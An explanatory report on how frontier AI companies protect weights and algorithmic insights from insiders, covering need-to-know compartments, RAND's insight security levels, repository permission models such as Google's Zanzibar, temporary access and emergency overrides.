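# Need-to-know teams, repository permissions and tamper-evident logs as protection for frontier AI research

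## What is being protected, and from whom

An AI company's internal access controls are the rules and systems that determine which of its own people can read, copy or change its code, data and research. Most businesses have some version of these controls, but they matter more at companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build frontier models (the most capable AI systems of their time), because a small amount of copied material there can contain the results of years of work. Three controls provide most of the protection. The company divides its research among teams, each of which learns only what its own tasks require. It sets permissions on each repository, where a team stores code and the history of its changes. It also keeps access logs, which show which account read, copied or changed what, and when, in a form that nobody can alter unnoticed.

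These controls guard mainly against insiders, meaning employees, contractors or partners who misuse their legitimate access. They also apply to outsiders who have taken over a staff account, since a stolen account looks the same in the systems as one used by its owner.

### The assets

The best-known asset is a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, stored as large files. The research organisation RAND (2024) studied how to protect them because they condense everything that went into training. It cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. A thief who has the files avoids that expense. The thief would still need computing power to run the model, which RAND estimated at under half a cent per thousand tokens (pieces of words). The thief would also need to know the architecture, the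 layout of the network, but the structure of the weights may reveal it.

Training code produces the weights, and inference code runs the finished model for users. Much of the value in both lies in algorithmic insights, which are techniques or design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to train. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, by a second RAND team (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), treats these insights as an asset in their own right. It cites an estimate that, for language models evaluated from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months.

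Companies often collect training data from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers, so a rival can get much of the raw text without stealing anything. The methods for choosing what to keep, how to clean it and in what proportions to mix it are harder to obtain. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count such methods as insights but leave raw datasets out of their definition. Experiment results are worth protecting even when the experiment failed, because a competitor who learns what does not work can avoid trying it.

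Unreleased plans and systems also need protection. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary, pointed out that models spend months in internal use before release. It gave the example of an OpenAI model that had reached gold-medal level on a leading mathematics competition but that the company did not intend to release for months. During such a period, what a system can do is itself confidential, and a person could reveal it in a single sentence.

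### Why an insight is harder to guard than a file

Training code takes far less time to send out of a network than model weights do, because it is much smaller. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, and sending one terabyte over a connection of 100 megabits per second takes about 22 hours, which gives a security team time to notice. A training codebase of 50,000 lines, at 40 characters a line, is two megabytes and takes less than a second to send over the same connection.

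Another reason weights are easier to protect than code is that few of the people who use them need to read the file itself. A company can keep the file on a small number of servers and let staff query the model through an interface, without giving them access to the file. It can't restrict access to code as tightly, because the engineers who improve code have to read it.

Insights are even harder to protect. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list four properties that affect how exposed an insight is: how large and complex it is, how many people need it for their work, where it exists (in code, documents, slides, chats or someone's memory), and whether outsiders can infer it from the finished product. A training recipe may exist in code, in an internal document and in its developers' memory, and protecting one form does not protect the others. They also found no strong link between how valuable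 an insight is and how hard it is to steal. For example, the attention mechanism behind the transformer, the network design underlying today's language models, is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

Such secrets can be defended. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who argued for much stricter security in his 2024 essay Situational Awareness, compared AI labs with quantitative trading firms. People at those firms told him that an hour's conversation could reveal enough to wipe out the firm's edge, but the firms still keep their secrets. He guessed that only dozens of people at a given lab need the implementation details of a given breakthrough, while thousands across the labs had access to the most important ones. He gave no count to support either figure. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues are less optimistic about limiting knowledge to small groups, because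 many techniques are useful only once engineers and infrastructure staff can apply them. For all three controls, the practical question is how few people a company can give access to without stopping the work.

A thief who steals model weights gets a working model that can be used immediately. A stolen research insight can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, but only if the thief has the computing power, data and engineers to use it. The insight also loses value as others discover it independently.

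### Who might take them

The mildest case is the curious employee who opens another team's repository or results because the system permits it. Curiosity is not among the 44 routes of attack that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list, and the employee may do no harm. But one more person now knows the material and may have a copy on a laptop, which opens several of the listed routes. The copy may be badly secured, or the employee may mention the material carelessly at a conference or reveal it to a stranger who asks friendly technical questions in order to obtain it.

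An employee who leaves to join or start a competitor is a more serious worry. Court cases over former Google and xAI engineers centre on such accusations. The employee may have legitimate access until their last day, and so can copy material without failing a permission check. Even one who copies nothing will remember some of the work, and may not realise that part of what they remember belongs to the company.

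Outsiders can also recruit or coerce an insider. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, first author of RAND's study of model weights, said that a competent recruiter builds a story around what the target already believes, such as that AI should be open to everyone or that the company is hiding what its models can do. The recruiter then asks for small favours, none of them alarming, and when the target finally refuses, can threaten to report the earlier ones. Some states threaten relatives instead. A well-resourced state can also train someone and send them to apply for a job, though Nevo could not say how often this happens. He thinks companies wrongly picture recruitment as a stranger offering millions for an act of betrayal, and trust their staff to refuse.

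He offered a calculation to show why numbers matter. Suppose a chief executive is 98 per cent sure of each of 50 people who can read the weights in full. If their choices are independent, the chance that none of them steals is

0.98^50 ≈ 0.36,

so the chance of at least one theft is almost two in three. With ten people it is about 18 per cent. The 2 per cent is a supposition about doubt, not a measured rate of theft, and the answer depends heavily on it: at one in a thousand, 50 people give a risk of about 5 per cent. But at that lower rate a company that opens a repository to 1,000 people is back at 63 per cent. The argument for fewer readers therefore survives a good deal of optimism about any single one.

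The last actor is an outsider who gains control of a staff account by tricking its owner, finding an exposed password or key, or working outward from another compromised machine. AI Frontiers recounts that in 2023 a hacker with no known ties to a government got into OpenAI's internal communications and took information about how its researchers design models. People can also expose access by accident, as a member of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency did in July 2025 with at least 52 of xAI's internal models. RAND notes that measures against insiders also reduce the risk from hijacked accounts, because they are designed for the possibility that the person behind an authorised account is hostile.

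The 20 experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted ranked recruitment, coercion and loose talk as the top dangers to algorithmic insights. The ranking is based on judgement rather than a count of incidents. It reflects what security professionals expect, since most of the 20 came from security work and only one listed AI research as a speciality.

### What a control can do

A control can prevent an act, limit the damage when prevention fails, detect what has happened, or deter people from trying. Need-to-know teams, repository permissions and tamper-evident logs differ in how much they do each of these.

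| Control | Prevent | Limit damage | Detect | Deter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Need-to-know teams | Keep people outside a project from learning its details in ordinary work | Main use: one person can give away only what that person knows | Shorten the list of suspects after a leak | Slight |
| Repository permissions | Main use: refuse any account without a grant | Cap what a misused or stolen account can reach | Refused requests are a warning, if someone logs them | Slight |
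| Tamper-evident logs | None | Indirect: early discovery can cut a theft short | Main use | Strong only if staff know of the logs and expect someone to read them |

Deterrence deserves more weight inside a company than it gets in most discussions of hacking. *Computer security in the real world* (Lampson, 2004) observes that security outside computing depends more on punishment than on locks, and that network attackers are hard to find, let alone punish. A company, by contrast, knows an employee's name and address, pays their salary and can take them to court. The threat of punishment is weaker against an employee whose family is in danger, and it barely deters an outsider using a stolen account, because the log will record the activity under the account owner's name.

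Access should follow two rules. Need to know means that a person gets information only if a current task requires it, regardless of seniority or general trustworthiness. Least privilege means that each account has only the permissions its task requires. The rules overlap, but a researcher may need to know how a training run mixes its data and still have no reason to hold an account that can change the mixture. Both rules are basic precautions. RAND puts least privilege in the lowest of its five security levels for weights, and informal need-to-know sharing in the second of the five for insights.

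To apply either rule, a system needs both authentication and authorization. *Requirements and Technology for Computer Security* defines authentication as determining who is responsible for a request. Authorization determines whom the organisation trusts for a given purpose, such as reading a particular file. A password and a security key provide only authentication, so a company can be certain that a request comes from a named employee and still have good reason to refuse it. The same work adds auditing, which means recording who did what and examining the record later.

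### One request, from start to finish

Suppose a researcher needs to read the repository that holds the training code to find out why a training run became unstable. The code belongs to a compartment, a defined body of information with its own list of people allowed to see it. Before she can open the repository, her manager explains the task to the person who keeps the list, and that person formally admits her, or "reads her in." An administrator then gives her account read-only access to the repository for the 30 days she expects to need.

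She signs in with a password and a physical security key and asks for a copy of the code. Lampson (2006), in *Practical Principles for Computer Security*, describes the general arrangement, in which a program called a guard stands between the requester and the resource. The guard first authenticates her, establishing which account the request comes from. It then looks for a rule that joins the account, the operation and the object, which here are her account, "read" and this repository. It finds one still in date and releases the code. It also logs the account, the time, the repository and the fact that she took a full copy. The company keeps that log where neither she nor the repository's administrators can edit it undetected.

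The same steps give different results depending on the person. If a curious colleague from another team makes the request, the guard finds no rule allowing it, refuses, and logs the refusal. If the researcher has secretly accepted a job elsewhere, every check passes, because she is who she claims to be and has permission. Only the log can help then, and only if someone asks why she copied the whole repository a week before resigning. A thief using her signed-in laptop also passes the checks, but gets only what her account can reach, which least privilege has limited to this repository and little else. If she describes the cause of the instability to a friend at a rival company, there is no request for the guard to check, and the loss is limited only by how little she knows of the rest of the company's work.

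Both people and programs make requests, and Lampson's scheme treats them alike. This has become important with AI coding assistants, which a company may allow to search its whole codebase. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that such an assistant can show users code from repositories their own accounts cannot open. This happens because the guard checks the assistant's permissions when it should check the user's.

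## Dividing research teams by need to know

Permissions and logs act on computer systems, so they can't protect what a person already knows. A company can protect that knowledge only by limiting how many people learn it, which is the purpose of a compartment. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat compartments as the central principle for protecting algorithmic insights and the biggest departure from how companies protect weights. Different people need different insights, so a company must control what its own teams share with each other as well as keep outsiders out.

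### Building and running a compartment

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest drawing compartment boundaries where people's access needs differ, and drawing them tightly around techniques that transfer easily to other models or will stay valuable for a long time. A company might separate research prototypes from production systems, present capabilities from future plans, or general techniques from those specific to dangerous capabilities. They leave the number of compartments to each company. A practical test is how many people need the material on both sides of a proposed boundary. If most of the data team needs the training team's recipe every week, a boundary between the two will mostly produce exceptions.

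The compartment has to cover every place the insight appears, including easily forgotten ones such as chat channels and abandoned repository branches. A written record lists the compartment's purpose, systems and repositories so that administrators know what to restrict.

Each compartment needs an owner who decides who gets access and what may leave. The owner must understand the work well enough to judge whether a request is necessary or just convenient, so it should usually be a senior researcher on the project. But that researcher also wants the project to move quickly, and may be tempted to approve requests without questioning them. A second approver from outside the team can correct for this.

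The owner keeps an authorization list of named people and what each may do. Every addition, removal or temporary exception needs documented approval. Someone regularly compares the list with the permissions that the computer systems and door locks enforce, because a person removed from the list may still be able to open the repository months later.

The compartment then gets a codeword unrelated to its subject, such as ALPINE. Staff outside the compartment will see the name in calendars, support tickets and budgets, so a descriptive name would reveal part of the secret. For the same reason, the table that matches codewords to subjects is confidential.

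Once the owner agrees to read someone in, the newcomer learns what the codeword covers, what members may tell outsiders and how to report a breach. They also sign a confidentiality agreement that names the compartment and sets out its rules, in addition to the general one that employees sign on joining. Neither agreement stops anyone from copying a file, but the specific one identifies which knowledge is secret, so a later claim of misunderstanding is harder to believe. An administrator opens the repositories and channels to the newcomer only after these steps. OpenAI's "tents", which confine discussion of a project to the people inside them, are a version of this arrangement.

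Reading someone out reverses these steps when the task ends. The owner removes their name from the list, administrators withdraw their access, and the person gives up any copies and is reminded that the agreement still binds them. They will remember what they learned, so if researchers change projects every few months, many more people will soon know a secret than are on the current list. Any estimate of risk should count the former members too.

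Some people need a result from the compartment but not the method behind it. A member writes them a sanitized summary that answers their question but leaves out the techniques and settings. Without these summaries, the owner would have to refuse each outside question or admit another person to the compartment.

### A compartment of 5,000 people

*Criminal Complaint* (Proudfoot, 2018), an FBI affidavit against a former Apple engineer, describes how Apple controlled knowledge of its self-driving vehicle project. An employee could receive information about the project only after "disclosure", Apple's term for being read in. Someone already disclosed had to sponsor the employee and submit a business justification through an internal tool. An administrator then approved or denied the request, and Apple kept a record of all disclosures. Members attended in-person secrecy training, where Apple told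 them not to share information even with their families. They could not read in colleagues on their own authority.

About 5,000 of Apple's more than 135,000 full-time employees had disclosure on the project, though Axios' *Why Apple needs (but hates) to sue leakers* (2018) cautioned that they were probably not all working on it. Disclosure alone did not give access to the project's confidential databases. Most members had to request that separately, and about 2,700 people had access to at least one database. Fortune (2019), reporting on a second engineer's case, put the number of "core" employees with full access at 1,200 and added that the building where they worked did not list the project.

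The arrangement kept some 130,000 people out but did much less to separate those inside from one another. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2023) concerns a third engineer, Weibao Wang, whose role on a team working on algorithms for labelling real-world objects gave him broad access to the databases. Prosecutors allege that he took the project's entire source code, and that he had signed an offer from a competitor's subsidiary more than four months before he resigned. He had signed Apple's confidentiality agreement, attended the secrecy training and held valid disclosure. If the allegation is true, Apple had established that he needed to know about the project, but not that he needed all of its code.

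### RAND's five levels

In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published a scale that relates the strictness of a company's compartments to the attacker it wants to stop. Each insight security level (ISL) includes the measures of the levels below it. The scale describes what protection against a given attacker would probably require, but the company decides which insights deserve that protection. A company could reasonably protect its weights at the fourth level and its insights at the second.

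| Level | Attacker it should stop | How the company divides knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | One amateur with several days and up to $1,000 | No compartments; ordinary security only |
| ISL2 | One professional with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Managers share sensitive research only with people who need it, without formal structures |
| ISL3 | Ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or an insider | Documented compartments with codewords, lists and specific agreements; systems enforce the lists and monitor what crosses between them |
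| ISL4 | 100 specialists with a year, up to $10 million and a state's resources | Separate encryption keys for each compartment; two people must act together to reach the most sensitive insights |
| ISL5 | 1,000 specialists with years, up to $1 billion and a leading state's resources | Separate isolated facilities; nobody belongs to two of the most sensitive compartments |

ISL3 is the first level on the scale that covers insiders. A company that relies on managers' discretion may keep out an opportunistic hacker, but by this measure it has no adequate defence against a senior researcher who decides to take its work. ISL3 adds technical enforcement of the lists, so that a friendly colleague can't just open the folder.

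At ISL3, someone who gains full control of a server can ignore its permission rules. ISL4 addresses this weakness by giving each compartment separate keys, so an intruder who controls every server in one compartment cannot read the files in others, even if they reach them. The operating system also marks each sensitive file and whatever users derive from it, and blocks marked material from going to unauthorized places. Independent testers try to cross each boundary. These measures limit a foreign state's spy on the staff to one compartment, though the spy remains hard to detect.

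ISL5 removes the digital connection between compartments. Staff carry data between them on controlled storage devices, with two people present. The compartments buy their equipment from different suppliers so that one corrupted supplier can't expose them all. Such facilities can take years to build.

The levels are based on the judgement of 20 experts, ten of whom attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten of whom contributed remotely. They marked on worksheets whether each route of attack was feasible for each class of attacker and whether defences could counter it. The RAND team combined the yes-or-no answers to each question into a score on a five-point scale, then subtracted one score from the other to find levels that were too weak or too strict. It interviewed eight of the experts and revised the draft after comments from participants and from people attending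 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

This is a reasonable way to order defences when nobody has data on how often they fail, but it can't show that a company at ISL3 loses fewer secrets than one at ISL2. Readers can't check the ratings, because the appendix that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite for the full scores doesn't contain them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues are also inconsistent about formal authorization lists, which one overview includes at ISL2 and the detailed account introduces only at ISL3. The experts agreed strongly that insights should be compartmentalized, but disagreed about whether the strictest measures justify the lost productivity and about the physical measures at the top of the scale. People from intelligence work mostly thought those physical measures were essential, while some from conventional cybersecurity thought they were unnecessary or poor value.

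### One fact from a secret recipe

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the levels with an invented company whose training team has found a recipe that greatly cuts the computing power a model needs. To decide which data to prioritise next, Dr Chen, who works on data, needs to know only how the recipe's savings vary with the mix of training data.

In a company without controls, an employee outside the training team asks a colleague over chat for the training recipe. He posts all of it in a channel that dozens of people can read, and she saves it to her laptop. A thief can then get something worth hundreds of millions of dollars by breaking into just one of those accounts or stealing the laptop. At ISL1, the company manages and encrypts its systems properly, but she can still read everything in the training team's repository, and so can anyone who steals any employee's password.

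At ISL2 she cannot open the repository, so her manager asks the head of the training team, who sends a summary of how the savings change with the data. The summary gives her what she needs. A thief who takes over her account gets the summary and her own team's files, but not the repository. This protection depends on the team head choosing to write a summary when forwarding the document would be quicker.

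ISL3 removes that choice. The recipe belongs to ALPINE and Chen works in SUMMIT, so ALPINE's owner has to authorize the exchange. An ALPINE researcher then writes the summary and sends it through a logged channel. Because nothing has passed from ALPINE to SUMMIT before, the monitoring system raises an alert. A single alert means little, but an insider who collects material from one compartment after another will produce a pattern of alerts.

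At ISL4, two ALPINE members must approve Chen's request. The transfer system re-encrypts her copy under SUMMIT's key. The copy also carries a hidden mark unique to her, so investigators can trace it if it turns up at a competitor. The limits on where the copy may go also apply to anything she writes from it. At ISL5, she doesn't know who works in ALPINE. Her request goes to administrators who may see that it exists but not its technical content. Two researchers write the answer, a security officer reviews it, and staff hand it over on a storage device at a set place.

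From ISL2 upwards, Chen learns roughly the same fact, and the added effort goes into preventing her, or someone using her account, from learning more. This works because her question can be answered without revealing the recipe. If she then asked why the savings disappear with certain data, an honest answer might reveal the technique. She could also reconstruct it from a long series of individually harmless summaries, so the owner needs to consider everything a team has already received as well as the latest request.

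### How much division reduces exposure

Nevo's calculation for 50 readers of the weights can serve as a general model of what a company gains from shorter lists. Suppose that *k* people have access to an insight and that each has a probability *p* of compromise in a given year, through recruitment, a stolen account or carelessness. If these events are independent, the chance of a breach is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

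If *p* is 0.5 per cent, or one person in 200 each year, the chance of a breach within the year is about 99 per cent with 1,000 people and about 14 per cent with 30.

Now suppose that a company has five insights and gives each to a separate group of 30. The chance that at least one group suffers a breach is

1 − 0.995^150 ≈ 53 per cent,

which is exactly the figure for a single group of 150 who know all five. Dividing the 150 people has not made a leak any less likely. It has changed how much each leak costs. In the undivided group, one compromised person gives away everything, so the company has a 53 per cent chance of losing all five insights. In the divided company, all five groups would have to fail separately, and the chance of that is

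(1 − 0.995^30)^5 ≈ 0.005 per cent.

On average, the undivided company loses 2.6 insights a year and the divided one loses 0.7. A company can make a breach less likely by cutting the number of readers, and it can independently limit how much a breach exposes by separating them.

This *p*, like Nevo's 2 per cent, is an assumption. At a tenth of the assumed rate, 1,000 people give a 39 per cent chance of a breach and 30 people give 1.5 per cent. As a crude comparison, prosecutors charged three engineers from Apple's project, where roughly 2,700 people had database access, or about one in 900. This can't serve as a general rate, because it leaves out anyone Apple didn't catch, charges are not convictions, and the project is known for these cases. It does suggest that assuming one in 200 is high but not absurd.

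The weaker assumption is that breaches are independent. A flaw in the company's sign-in system, or a corrupted software package that every team installs, can open several compartments at once. The experts rated attacks through software suppliers as highly feasible for attackers at every level. If a failure that opens all five compartments has a 1 per cent chance of happening in a year, the chance of losing all five insights is at least 1 per cent, nearly 200 times what the formula gives. Correlation need not make a first breach more likely, though, because failures that happen together leave more years with none.

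Shared staff have a similar effect. Suppose five people belong to all five groups. The chance that at least one of them is compromised in a year is about 2.5 per cent, and any one of them can give away everything. A single shared administrator raises the chance of a total loss about a hundredfold, from 0.005 per cent to about 0.5 per cent. A company that has already made its groups small may therefore gain more by removing overlaps than by cutting each group from 30 people to 25.

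The model also treats *p* as fixed, although attackers choose their targets. An attacker who wants a particular insight and has learned who is on its list can concentrate on those 30 people. Each of them will then be at higher risk than the average employee, and the estimate of 14 per cent will be too low.

### Where compartments fail

Managers are the most obvious overlap between teams. A research director who decides how much computing power each project gets has to compare results across all of them. Often the director needs to know only the outcome, for example that ALPINE has cut the cost of a training run by a fifth, and not the method. But directors who used to be researchers tend to want the method too, and few of their subordinates are in a position to refuse. At ISL5, nobody may belong to two of the most sensitive compartments at once. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge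 that this is especially hard in AI, where researchers often have to combine insights from several areas.

The engineers who run the computing clusters, backups and build systems work across team boundaries and can often read whatever passes through those systems, without needing to understand the research. Separate keys help because an engineer can store and copy an encrypted file without being able to open it. But a training run needs the readable version, so at some point that version is on a machine that somebody administers. One measure at ISL3 is to assemble the sensitive parts only when a job runs and remove them afterwards, which leaves fewer complete copies for an administrator or an intruder to find.

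An AI assistant can leak information between compartments even if it checks each user's permissions, because it may repeat what it learned in training. Fortune (2026) described this problem for intelligence agencies, where an assistant trained on every secret could reveal any of them, but one trained on too few can't do its job. Anyone who can question an assistant trained on ALPINE's documents may be able to extract what it learned. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend that a company review any use of such documents for training and keep the resulting model within the same boundary as the documents. This prevents the leak, but the company must then run a separate assistant for each compartment or accept one trained on fewer documents.

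Ordinary conversation gets around the controls more easily than any of these. Two researchers may compare notes over lunch, or one may describe a "hypothetical" problem in a company-wide channel, and no system records a transfer between compartments. A slide at an all-staff meeting, or a whiteboard or screen in a shared office, can also reveal a result to people outside the compartment. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment at 46 companies in which testers tried to obtain sensitive information just by looking, and succeeded in 91 per cent of attempts. Separate rooms and channels reduce this exposure. Beyond that, the boundary depends on whether members accept the reasons for it, because staff will not keep following a rule they regard as pointless.

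Division works best for something like a large training pipeline, where a thief who has one part still has to build the rest. It offers little protection for insights that are valuable on their own. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique that uses people's ratings to make a language model more helpful. A thief who took its core idea before publication could have used it without any of the inventors' other secrets. For a company with five such insights, the 53 per cent chance of losing at least one matters much more than the tiny chance of losing all five. The company's main protection is to limit each insight to a few people.

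Boundaries also become outdated as research changes. For example, a method for choosing data becomes part of the training recipe, and two teams that were kept apart in January need each other's work by June. If the compartments stay the same, their owners will either grant exceptions until nearly everyone has access to both, or refuse them and push researchers into sharing work through private messages, where the people responsible for monitoring can't see it. A steady flow of requests between the same two groups is a sign that the boundary is in the wrong place, and the owners should then merge the compartments or redraw them. They should also dissolve a compartment once a rival has published the same idea, because its restrictions then burden its members without protecting a secret.

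## Setting permissions repository by repository

Computers enforce a compartment's member list only after someone turns it into permissions. For code, this usually means setting permissions on each repository.

### Four ways to decide who may read

The simplest method is to give each repository an access list that names each account and what it may do. This suits a repository with ten readers, since its owner can check the whole list in a minute. But a company with 1,000 staff and 2,000 repositories has two million account-repository pairs, and nobody can keep a separate decision about each pair up to date.

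Roles reduce this work because an administrator can give permissions to a role, such as "training engineer", and assign people to it. A change of job then needs one edit instead of dozens. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include role-based access at ISL2. A role describes a job, but need to know depends on the task, so two training engineers on different projects need different repositories. The company could create a role for every combination of job and project, but even six jobs and 20 projects would make 120 roles. Administrators who find that unmanageable tend to merge roles, which gives everyone in a merged role the permissions of all the original ones.

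A third method, attribute-based access, decides each request by checking attributes of the person, the resource and the circumstances at that moment. The rule for ALPINE's code might allow reading only if the account belongs to the ALPINE project, the company manages the laptop, and the request comes from an approved location. A thief who has a researcher's password but uses another computer would then be refused. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues introduce attribute-based access at ISL3. The method works only if the staff directory and similar records are up to date.

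The fourth method bases access on relationships between users, groups and objects. It suits large companies, where groups often contain other groups and a repository may inherit permissions from the project it belongs to.

All four can treat reading and changing as separate permissions. Many software teams require a second engineer to approve any change to important code. This protects the code against errors and sabotage but doesn't keep it secret, because anyone who can read it can copy it.

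### Zanzibar and a nested group

Pang, Caceres and colleagues (2019), in *Zanzibar*, described Google's system for storing and checking permissions based on relationships. The services they name include Drive, Photos and YouTube but not the company's source code, though the same structure would work for repositories. Zanzibar stores each permission as a relation tuple, a short record of the form

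object#relation@user,

which means that the user has that relation to the object. In place of a single user, a tuple can name a set, such as all the members of a group.

Suppose that ALPINE's owner lets the training group read the project's repository. Someone later adds the night rota to the training group, so that whoever is on call can repair failed training runs. Chen, the data researcher from SUMMIT, takes a turn on the rota. With names in place of the numbers that Zanzibar uses for accounts, the stored tuples are:

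| Tuple | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `repo:alpine#reader@group:training#member` | Members of the training group may read ALPINE's repository |
| `group:training#member@group:night-rota#member` | Members of the night rota count as members of the training group |
| `group:night-rota#member@chen` | Chen is a member of the night rota |

To decide whether a user *U* belongs to a set *S*, Zanzibar looks for a tuple that puts *U* in *S* directly. If there is none, it looks for any other set *S′* inside *S* and repeats the check there. So CHECK(*U*, *S*) is true if

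- the tuple *S*@*U* exists, or
- a tuple *S*@*S′* exists and CHECK(*U*, *S′*) is true.

When Chen asks to read the repository, no tuple lists her as a reader, but one lists the members of the training group. The check moves to that group, where no tuple lists Chen but one lists the members of the night rota. A tuple for the rota lists Chen, which makes her a member of the training group, so she can read the repository.

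ALPINE's owner never approved Chen. An owner who looked at the repository's own entry would see only one group, with a sensible name. If an administrator deletes the second tuple, the check stops at the training group without reaching Chen and denies her access.

Pang and colleagues provide separate operations for reading the stored tuples and for expanding them into the full set of people with access. Only the expanded set would show the owner that Chen can read ALPINE's code. The stored tuples also leave out permissions that come from general rules, such as a rule that anyone who can edit a file can view it. A reverse query lists the objects to which a given user has a given relation, according to OpenFGA's *What is Google Zanzibar?*, the documentation of an open-source system with the same design. This query is just as useful when someone changes teams or a thief takes over an account.

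Following chains takes time when groups are deeply nested, so for some services Google calculates part of the answer in advance. One index lists the groups to which each user directly belongs, and another lists every group inside a given group, at any depth. The night rota is on both Chen's list and the training group's list, so she is a member of the training group. Pang and colleagues note that adding or deleting one tuple can require tens of thousands of updates to these indexes, which suggests how much access a single edit to a group can change.

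Removing someone's access may not take effect everywhere at once. Suppose an administrator takes Chen off the rota at noon and an ALPINE researcher saves an improved recipe a moment later. Google keeps copies of its permission data in more than 30 places, and a server with an outdated copy could still let Chen read the new recipe. Pang and colleagues call this the "new enemy" problem. To solve it, the application that stores the recipe gets a token from Zanzibar that encodes the time of the change, and saves the token with the new version. Every later request to read that version includes the token, so Zanzibar uses permissions at least that recent. A check on an older file may use slightly older permissions, but this matters less because Chen could have read that file before her removal.

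In 2018 Zanzibar handled more than 10 million queries a second over more than two trillion tuples, and it completed about 95 per cent of ordinary checks within roughly 10 milliseconds. An AI company with a few thousand staff has far less to check, so computing load is a poor reason to keep permissions coarse. Most of the effort goes into deciding who needs access to what, which people have to do.

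### Hiding part of a codebase

Precise rules about who can see what are of limited use if a company can only restrict access to a whole codebase. Git, which most software teams use to track changes to code, cannot restrict who reads a single directory. Someone who can read a repository can normally "clone" it, which copies all its files and every earlier version of them. If a team deletes a secret file, it stays in the history, where any reader can recover it.

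Hiding a branch of a Git repository is not a dependable way to keep it secret. Git's documentation warns that its protocols for exchanging changes "are not designed to prevent one side from stealing data" that the other side did not mean to share. To avoid sending the same data twice, the two sides exchange lists of what they already hold, and a malicious user can exploit this exchange to obtain data they are not supposed to see. The documentation recommends keeping private data in a separate repository.

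Suppose that ALPINE's recipe occupies one directory in a training repository that 300 engineers use. To hide it, the team moves the directory to a new repository with its own permissions, then removes it from the old repository's current files and history. The team still has to deal with the clones on as many as 300 laptops, which contain the old history. After the move, a change that affects both the recipe and the code around it needs matching changes in both repositories. The other engineers also need a way to test their code with the recipe without reading it. The company can run the recipe as a service that accepts a job and returns the result.

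Google keeps most of its code in one shared repository, which its engineers value for productivity, and can attach access lists to individual files. In 2016 most of the repository was open to everyone who used it, but Google restricted important configuration files and files containing business-critical algorithms. It could do this because engineers worked through a central service that could check their access to each file as they opened it.

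Restricting chosen files avoids the work of splitting a repository, but the open files may reveal what the restricted ones contain. A test can show what a hidden function does, and a commit message can explain why a change made training cheaper. The approach also requires someone to recognise that a file is sensitive before others read it. An experiment may look ordinary for weeks and become valuable when its results arrive, and by then anyone in the company could have opened it. For new research, it is safer to start with a closed repository and open it later, because restricting a file does not undo what people have already learned from it.

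### Temporary access and approval

Even a well-chosen permission creates unnecessary risk if it outlasts the task. Just-in-time access grants permission for a stated reason and a limited time, then removes it automatically. At ISL3, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply it to the administrators of systems that hold insights. An administrator cites a support ticket or change request and receives a credential that works only for that job and soon expires. The system records how the credential is used. For routine work, the administrator uses an ordinary account with few permissions.

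A company can treat reading a repository in the same way, and OpenAI has an internal tool, AccessManager, for managing access requests. Suppose that 40 engineers each need a sensitive repository for three days in every 90. If all 40 have permanent access, a thief who takes over any of their accounts can read the code immediately. With three-day grants, the average number of accounts with access at any moment is

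40 × 3/90 ≈ 1.3,

and a thief who takes over one of the 40 at random has about a 3 per cent chance of finding the repository open. This advantage shrinks if the thief can keep control of the account and wait, because each engineer will need the repository at some point in the quarter. The thief could also submit a request in the engineer's name. Temporary access does even less against an insider with a real task, who can clone the repository on the first day and keep the clone after the permission expires.

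Multi-party approval makes false requests harder to get through, because a request takes effect only after one or more other people approve it. An approver who knows the work may notice that the request doesn't fit it, or may ask the engineer in person whether she made it. Encryption can enforce the ISL4 rule that nobody reaches the most sensitive insights alone. For example, a company can split a key into five shares so that unlocking the files takes any three of them. An administrator who secretly adds an account to the permission list then still can't read the files. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call for split keys for the most sensitive secrets from ISL3 onwards.

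Requiring a manager's approval for access adds little protection if the manager always agrees. A manager who receives 30 requests a day, most with "debugging" as the stated reason, has no time to investigate them and soon learns that refusing one leads to a complaint. A manager who receives fewer requests, each naming a specific task, is more likely to spot a false one.

### When exceptions become routine

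A training run on thousands of chips may fail at night while the person who approves access is asleep. Many organisations therefore provide an emergency override, often called "break-glass" access, which lets someone open a restricted resource immediately without approval. The system alerts the security team, ends the access after a short time and marks it for review.

Hospitals commonly give staff access to patient records according to their roles. They have long let staff override these limits when necessary, because a doctor with an emergency patient can't wait for an administrator. In *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, Røstad and Edsberg (2006) examined the access logs of a Norwegian hospital system for electronic patient records and found that staff used overrides too often, and too widely, for this to count as an exception.

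The staff weren't necessarily abusing the override. Care is unpredictable and often involves several departments, so a role can't be defined in advance to cover every record a nurse or doctor will need. When the rules block access that the work requires, staff learn to use the override routinely. Someone who looks at a record out of curiosity then leaves the same kind of log entry as thousands of colleagues doing their jobs.

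Reviewing overrides afterwards is a poor substitute for better access rules. *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems*, a Norwegian thesis, simulated role-based access and concluded that a large hospital could not feasibly audit every override. Auditing even a few per cent would be a very large job. The thesis judged that the problem would probably ease under a system that opens a patient's record in response to a decision about that patient's care. Such a system would also save much of the time staff spend unblocking records they need every day.

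An AI company would have the same difficulty. If 1,000 engineers each use an override once a week and a proper review takes ten minutes, reviewing them all takes 167 hours a week, which is more than four people could do full time. Reviewing a random 5 per cent sample takes about eight hours, but each misuse then has only a one-in-20 chance of being reviewed. If there are only ten overrides a week, one person can review them all in less than two hours.

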